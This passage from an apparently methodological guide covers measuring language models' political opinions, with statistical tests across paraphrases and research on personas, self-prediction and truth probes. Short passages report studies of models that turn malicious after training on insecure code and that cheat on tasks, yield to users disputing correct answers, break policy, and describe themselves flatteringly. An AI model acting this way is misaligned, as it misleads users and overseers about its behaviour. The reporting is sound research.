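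The left-leaning and right-leaning arms average $(0.85+0.25)/2=0.55$, the same as with random answers. A user who asks the question without any examples gets "yes" 70% of the time, so the average doesn't show that the two personas cancel out or that the model is close to undecided. It also doesn't show how much the examples matter, because a model that ignored them and gave 0.55 in both arms would have the same average.

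The average also depends on how many sets of each kind the researcher includes. With three left-leaning sets for every right-leaning one, it would be $0.75\times0.85+0.25\times0.25=0.70$, and the same model would seem to lean clearly to the left.

Questionnaire Modeling takes its mix of example answers from a real population, so the mix isn't arbitrary. If 55% of the respondents had said "yes", an average of 0.55 would give a bias of zero, even though the default answer here is 0.70. Haller and colleagues accept this consequence. By their definition, a model that always favours one side, whatever the examples, is more biased than one whose answers change with them.

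### Testing whether a difference is more than luck

A drop from 0.70 to 0.55 could be a real effect of the examples or an accident of the wording. A researcher who tries eight paraphrases and collects 100 replies to each in each arm has 1,600 replies, and a standard test would treat them all as separate pieces of evidence even though they come from only eight wordings. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this pseudoreplication, a term from biology for counting repeated measurements as if they were independent.

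*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a closely related error, the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers test one set of materials and then make a claim about all materials of that kind. Collecting more replies to the same eight wordings doesn't help with this. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with only one reply per wording, researchers may mistake the randomness of the model's replies for an effect of the prompt.

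*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) shows how serious the problem can be. The researchers had models play shoppers and asked whether each shopper would want what a customer had described. All 50 descriptions were paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers. The researchers divided the descriptions into two groups and tested for a difference, although none existed. A valid test at the 5% level should find one about 5% of the time. With 50 simulated shoppers, the standard sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each group, found one in 31% to 72% of trials for nine of the ten models, while the tenth model always said "yes".

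The sign test failed because a particular wording tends to move all the shoppers in the same direction, so their answers aren't independent. The same would happen with simulated voters. Helm and Priebe propose a test that uses the paraphrases as the units instead, and it gave false alarms at most 8% of the time. For two arms that share the same paraphrases, it works as follows:

1. For each paraphrase, average the replies in each arm and subtract one average from the other.
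2. Average these differences over all paraphrases.
3. Switch the signs of the differences in every possible combination and recalculate the average each time.
4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the examples had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the real average should be typical of the averages produced by switching signs. Suppose eight paraphrases give differences between the random-answer and no-example arms of −30, −25, −22, −20, −15, −12, −6 and +10 points, which average −15. Only six of the $2^8=256$ combinations of signs give an average of at least 15 points in either direction, so the p-value is $6/256=0.023$. A drop this large would be unusual if the examples had no effect.

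The test needs enough paraphrases. With five there are only 32 combinations, and at least two of them always match the real result, so the p-value can't be below $2/32=0.063$. Six is the minimum for reaching 0.05, and 20 or more would be much better. Helm and Priebe also advise spending a limited budget on more paraphrases instead of more repeats. With a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, they detected a difference between sneakers and boots 49% of the time using five paraphrases and 20 repeats, but 100% of the time using 20 paraphrases and five repeats. (The 49% is presumably possible only because they estimated p-values from a random selection of sign combinations instead of using all 32.)

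The unit of analysis depends on the claim. The calculation above supports a claim about one target question under other wordings. For a claim about political questions in general, the researcher should average over the paraphrases first and use one difference per question. With seven questions, the p-value can be as low as $2/128=0.016$, but only if all seven differences have the same sign. A claim about left-leaning examples in general needs several sets of left-leaning examples, with one difference per set. Otherwise the result might be due to a single striking answer in the only set the researcher tried.

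Larger designs may need a statistical model that handles several of these sources of variation at once. Lin recommends a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the arm while letting each conversation and each question have its own typical score. Kamal and colleagues used a related method, generalized estimating equations, which accounts for answers to the same question being similar. Neither method makes up for having few models. With fewer than five, Lin advises describing the results for those models without generalising to others.

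Comparing six arms with the no-example arm on seven questions gives 42 tests, of which about two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. Lin suggests choosing one or a few main comparisons before collecting the data and correcting for how many there are. The other comparisons are still worth reporting as exploratory results.

### What to report

Readers can judge a result from example turns only if they know how the researcher obtained it. A study should report at least:

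- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering;
- the complete prompts, including the system prompt, the layout, and the source and order of the example answers;
- the share of valid replies and refusals in each arm, before any rescaling of "yes" and "no";
- the result of every arm separately, as well as any average over them;
- the gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning arms, and the distance of each from the answer without examples;
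- the spread across paraphrases, example orders and option orders, with the number of each;
- for Questionnaire Modeling, the accuracy, the human share of "yes" and the score for always predicting the more common answer, next to the bias;
- the unit of the significance test, the number of independent units and the comparisons chosen in advance;
- the raw replies and the code, since a company may change or withdraw the model.

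## When the result may be called the model's opinion

Suppose a chat model answers in favor of a later retirement age when a researcher asks it directly, but against one when the prompt first shows eight other questions answered by a left-wing respondent. The researcher can report both results accurately, but saying what "the model thinks" about retirement is harder because it requires choosing between them.

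A person's opinion is a fairly stable attitude that shows up in more than one setting. Someone who favours later retirement will probably tell a pollster so, argue for it with friends and vote accordingly. Researchers disagree about whether anything in a language model can be called an opinion in the same sense. Some apply the word to the model's default answer, some to the views expressed by the assistant persona that training produces, and some to a pattern of answers across many contexts. Others think a model has no single opinion. None of these positions depends on whether the model is conscious.

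### The default answer

The simplest position is that a model's opinion is whatever it answers without examples or an assigned persona. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) tested ChatGPT this way, using the 30-question short version of the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire and telling it to reply only with one of the four permitted answers. The Smartvote website then produced a political profile and a list of the closest candidates, as it would for a voter. Seven of the twelve closest candidates belonged to the Green Liberals or their youth wing.

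There is a good practical case for this position. Most people who ask a chat model about politics don't type in sixty answered questions first, so they see the default answer. The direction of the lean also seems fairly stable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the use of the Political Compass partly by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on a range of tests. When Röttger and colleagues worded their request for an opinion in ten ways, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model came out as left-wing and libertarian every time.

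How far the two models leaned depended on the wording of the question. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 on a scale from −10 to +10. For both models, changing the wording could move the result by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

Even the direction of a model's political lean may depend on the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares the same models on 67 Smartvote questions and on proposals from Swiss referendums. The models looked progressive on the questionnaire but centrist on the referendums. If a default answer is an opinion, it may hold only for the kind of question the researcher asked.

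### No single opinion

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) argues against treating a model as an individual, because a model can express many perspectives and the prompt determines which one it expresses. The paper compares the model to a quantum particle, which is in a mixture of states until a measurement produces one. A bare survey question is also a prompt, so on this view no way of asking is neutral.

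Researchers gave a March 2023 version of ChatGPT two questionnaires, one covering ten personal values and the other six cultural ones, in contexts unrelated to values. In some runs, each question followed a conversation about chess, grammar or jokes. In others, it followed a Wikipedia paragraph about a kind of music or came in an unusual format such as computer code. They asked each question separately, with the answer options in 50 different orders.

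The conversation topic and the text format each significantly affected all sixteen values, and the music paragraphs affected thirteen. For example, asking the questions as C++ code instead of as a chat lowered the score for benevolence. The changes were often larger than those psychologists had recorded in people, even over eight years of early adulthood.

This is strong evidence against reading too much into one questionnaire, but it comes mainly from one old model. It also doesn't show that chat models have no default speaker. In the long role-playing conversations described earlier, assigned characters faded into the ordinary assistant, which suggests that the assistant is the default.

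If Kovač and colleagues are right, an answer given after example turns is as genuine as a default answer, but it would be a mistake to report it without the examples.

### The assistant as the holder of opinions

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), offers an explanation of why one speaker might be special. Instruction tuning refines one of the many personas that a base model can imitate, and they call this one the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and values to the network itself, but reasonable to attribute them to a character it simulates. Similarly, readers can say what Elizabeth Bennet thinks of Mr Collins without supposing that the novel has opinions.

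Some of the evidence comes from side effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests may also start to express a desire to harm people, though the training examples contain no mention of harm. This makes sense if the training makes a malicious character more likely. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it then shows only that the character follows instructions.

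There is also evidence in models' activations. Marks and colleagues describe work that found a direction in them that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end can make it respond as if it were not an AI.

Before instruction tuning became standard, researchers made a base model behave like an assistant by placing fourteen example conversations before the user's request. On this account, political example turns work the same way but bring out a different character, so the answer that follows them is not the Assistant's.

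The account also supports Röttger and colleagues' objection to forced choices. If the Assistant normally declines to take sides on abortion, a forced "yes" may not be any character's view.

Some observations fit the account less well. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which the user tosses a coin to choose Claude's next task, and had the model continue the user's text. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Perhaps the Assistant's traits carry over when the model writes as other speakers, or perhaps the network has acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues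 leave this open, and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then corrected itself, apparently because of a label bias toward "no" on simple yes/no questions about arithmetic. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly. A "no" to nuclear power could have the same cause, so an opinion researcher has to distinguish the Assistant's opinion from a poor portrayal of it. But this explanation is hard to disprove if any awkward answer can count as a poor portrayal.

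### A tendency across contexts

Haller and colleagues' Questionnaire Modeling averages over many respondents' examples, so it doesn't need a neutral prompt. Kovač and colleagues start from a very different metaphor but likewise recommend studying how a model's answers change from one context to another.

The bias score has the drawback of partly reflecting the model's confidence. Suppose half of the respondents say "yes" and half say "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for everyone in the first group and 0.40 for everyone in the second, so the answer it rates more likely is always right. Its average probability of "yes" is still 0.675, compared with an actual share of 0.5, so its bias is +17.5 points. This bias arises because the model is more certain about one group than the other, and it would be odd to call that an opinion.

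The contexts are also all of one kind, since every prompt is a Swiss questionnaire, even though the respondents differ. The average doesn't cover other contexts, such as a request for help with a speech about pensions. "Bias", the word they use, therefore seems to describe their result better than "opinion".

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

An opinion should help predict what a model does outside the questionnaire. Most early studies didn't check this. By February 2024, Röttger and colleagues had found 12 articles that gave the Political Compass to language models, and 10 of them used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. Some of the articles described this as a way to reveal the model's inherent biases.

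Röttger and colleagues found that pressing a model to choose an answer changed its behaviour. Without that pressure, even the most compliant model failed to give a valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and in the short texts described earlier, two models reversed many of their multiple-choice positions. They recommended that researchers test models in the way people are likely to use them and limit their claims to that use. The models they tested are no longer current, but later studies have found similar gaps with other methods.

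In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked seven models from the Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5 families to write statements as people with particular views, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposing positions each statement supported. A model's steerability towards a position is the share of its statements that supported that position when the persona was meant to hold it.

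The researchers also asked each model the original survey questions without a persona. Models were more steerable towards the position they had chosen in only 51.5% of cases, which is about chance. Survey answers explained less than 2% of the variation in steerability ($R^2=0.018$).

A good debater can argue against their own opinion, so a model that can be steered toward a view doesn't necessarily agree with it. In some cases, there was also little variation to explain. GPT-3.5 reached 100% on political personas with no stated demographic group, so neither side of those questions was easier for it. The study shows that a default survey answer is a poor guide to which speakers a model can imitate, but not that the answer is meaningless.

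The same experiment qualifies the idea that a model contains many speakers. On political questions, average steerability was 92.5% for personas with views typical of their group and 75.9% for those with an atypical view. Yet 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The speakers a model produces most easily may therefore be more stereotyped than the population.

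A more direct test is whether questionnaire answers match the way a model responds to ordinary requests. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models standard questionnaires on values and personality. They then took 104 real questions that people had sent to chatbots, advice columns or Reddit, and measured the probabilities each model gave to five prewritten responses to each question. Earlier research had established which values and traits people associate with each response. A model that gave high probabilities to responses expressing benevolence, for example, scored high on benevolence.

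The table shows the average correlation between the resulting rankings of values or traits, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Responses to real questions and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Responses to real questions and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the responses. One likely reason is that it is obvious what questionnaire items measure, so a model can recognise the trait and give a consistent, socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote the items to hide their purpose, the models' answers became less consistent. In people, by contrast, questionnaire scores helped predict which of the responses they identified with.

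Song and colleagues also assigned demographic personas. The personas shifted the models' questionnaire answers in the same directions as in real people, but these shifts did not appear in the responses to real questions. It has yet to be tested whether a persona built from example turns would carry over any better. The averages also hide large differences between models. The correlation with the short questionnaire ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, though it was based on ranking only five personality traits. The models were also rating prewritten responses, not writing their own.

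The evidence from newer models concerns a related kind of question, in which the researcher asks a model what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, on behaviours such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, cheating on tasks and breaking company policy. They then had each model predict how often it would behave this way in different situations. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows how well various predictions correlated with a model's actual behaviour.

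| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

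Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. It mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, the models' predictions from a description averaged 15 percentage points lower when they were about themselves. The larger models did not show clearly better self-knowledge.

The last row is evidence against the idea that models have no stable tendencies. Their behaviour was regular enough to predict from that of other models, so the tendencies exist, but the models' own statements describe them badly. This fits the Assistant account fairly well if the character draws on what people have written about AI assistants in general. It also means that asking the Assistant is a poor way to find out how a particular model differs from the rest.

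These results don't settle whether a model's stated political views predict its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar cite other studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings, and a model might describe its honesty inaccurately but its view of nuclear power accurately. The obvious test would be to compare a model's survey answers on energy with the slant of the briefings it writes on the subject. Until a researcher has done something like this, it is best to report questionnaire results only as evidence of how a model answers questionnaires.

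### What changes inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's activations can test whether examples change only what the model says or also its internal representations. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried this with factual beliefs in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They worked mostly with Llama 3.3 70B and used 15 historical personas: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

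For each persona, they collected false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the aether. They matched these with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They then gave the model either a system prompt describing the persona or up to 32 biographical questions with first-person answers, which never named the person.

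To look inside the model they used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements, then recorded its score for each of the persona's statements. With $B$ for the average score of the false statements the persona would have believed and $F$ for those it would have rejected, the effect of the persona is

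$$\text{gap} = (B_{\text{persona}}-B_{\text{plain}})-(F_{\text{persona}}-F_{\text{plain}})$$

A positive gap doesn't mean that the probe started to rate the persona's false beliefs as true. In one comparison, the system prompt lowered $B$ by 0.91 and $F$ by 1.88, so the gap was $-0.91+1.88=+0.97$. The probe rated both kinds of statement as less true than before, but the drop was smaller for the ones the persona believed.

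In the paper's main comparison, the gap is +0.46 for 32 examples and +0.86 for the system prompt, both at layer 56 of 80. The paper also gives results for layer 30, which are easy to confuse with these.

| | Layer 30 | Layer 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with 32 examples | +0.88 | +0.46 |
| Gap with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.86 |
| Probe's accuracy at ranking a true statement above a false one in chat format | About 50% (chance) | 92% |

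At layer 56, the examples had about half the effect of the system prompt. At layer 30, their effects were nearly equal, but the probe, trained on plain text, no longer separated true statements from false ones in chat format at that layer. The layer 56 figures are therefore more reliable.

These results still don't show that examples produce a shallower kind of role-play. The model identified itself as the persona 100% of the time with the system prompt, but only 50.4% of the time with 32 examples. With examples, the rate was 80% to 100% for famous people and 0% for some obscure ones. The gap may be smaller simply because the examples often failed to establish who was speaking.

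Sturgeon and colleagues used two kinds of control to check that the gap came from the persona. One replaced the biographical facts with neutral ones, about Antarctica for example, and the other used facts shuffled together from the other personas. The main text reports that these controls do not reproduce the effect, but the appendix shows that they partly did in Llama. The right person's facts produced a gap of +0.88, shuffled facts +0.67 and neutral facts +0.33 or +0.36. About three-quarters of the gap appeared even with the wrong people's biographies.

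The paper doesn't name the layer for these controls, but +0.88 matches layer 30, where the probe was unreliable, so the controls shouldn't be compared with the +0.46 from layer 56. The smaller Qwen 3 8B is a better test because its probe worked well in chat format. In that model, the right facts gave +1.18 and the shuffled facts gave −0.27, as expected if the persona mattered. But one set of neutral facts gave −2.24, so unrelated text could move the measure further than the persona did.

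Other evidence from the study suggests that models hold role-played beliefs only weakly. The researchers trained models on 300 in-character answers per persona. In Llama, this raised the personas' false beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, these models stood by such a belief 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a true statement the persona also accepted. A more thorough method of character training raised the 14.2% to 62.3%, but a few example turns seem unlikely to do more than the 300 training examples did.

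### Why facts are a poor guide to opinions

The aether claim is false whoever is speaking, and a model that plays Darwin still needs its knowledge of physics for other conversations, so it keeps that knowledge while playing the role. By contrast, "The retirement age should rise" has no correct answer in the training data. The model may have learned only that some people say yes and others say no. In that case, a political answer given after example turns doesn't hide the model's real opinion, because the model has no opinion on the question.

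A truth probe can't resolve this, because nobody can label 800 political opinions as true or false to train it. If it were applied to opinions, it might respond to how familiar or plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen even with the historical beliefs in their study.

The truth probe might also be measuring the wrong thing. The researchers trained a second probe to separate what a persona would have believed from what it would have rejected, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction in the activations was almost unrelated to the truth direction. If the model represents opinions in a similar way, example turns could greatly change which views it treats as the speaker's own while the truth probe detected almost no change. However, the second probe may have responded to the type of statement instead, since outdated science has a recognisable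 style.

Asking the question can also change the state the researcher wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, in eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. During ordinary conversations, they asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading before the question, but more strongly related to its reading at the start of the answer. The question moved that reading by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A neutral question about the length of the last response moved it just as far.

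These were feelings, not opinions, but a survey question could have a similar effect. A probe reading taken as the model begins to answer may reflect the reply it is preparing rather than a view it already held. To study opinions, a researcher could train a probe on the positions a model takes by default on many issues, test it on issues left out of training, and take readings before and after the question. Some questions would need to be worded in favor of a position and others against it, so that the probe doesn't just learn to detect "yes".

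### Wording the claim

Much of the disagreement between the four positions disappears once it is clear whether a claim is about the Assistant or the model as a whole. The same model can play the Assistant and a conservative character with a different opinion. If right-leaning examples reverse the answer, that is evidence against a claim about the model as a whole, but not against a claim about the Assistant, because the examples get the model to answer as a different character.

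"Opinion" seems a fair word when the Assistant gives the answer freely, keeps to it when the wording changes, and shows the same view in other tasks. If it declines to take a side, or the answer depends on the format, there is probably no opinion on that question to report.

A high average alone does not show that the model favours "yes" across contexts. The table below gives the probabilities of "yes" for two models. Model A has the invented results from the previous section, and Model B is a second invented case.

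| Context | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left-leaning examples | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Right-leaning examples | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Both averages are above one half, but Model A favours "no" after right-leaning examples. Only Model B favours "yes" in every context the researcher tried, and it might not in others.

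The table below gives wordings that different designs can support when the target question is about a later retirement age. Each wording should also name the model version.

| What the researcher did | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|
| Used one set of example turns and one wording | "With these examples, the model answered yes." |
| Gave the model one respondent's earlier answers and checked the prediction | "The model correctly predicted that this respondent would say yes." |
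| Compared left-leaning and right-leaning examples | "The model said yes less often after the left-leaning examples." |
| Averaged over many respondents with Questionnaire Modeling | "Given these politicians' other answers, the model overestimates their support by 10 points." |
| Asked without examples but required a yes or no | "When it had to choose, the model answered yes in 70% of runs." |
| Asked without examples, allowed it to decline, and varied the wording and format | "When asked directly, the assistant usually supports a later retirement age." |
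| Did the same, and also examined advice and essays on pensions | "The assistant favours a later retirement age, and this shows in what it writes for users." |
| Found a majority of "yes" without examples, after opposed sets of examples and in ordinary tasks | "The model favours yes across the contexts tested." |
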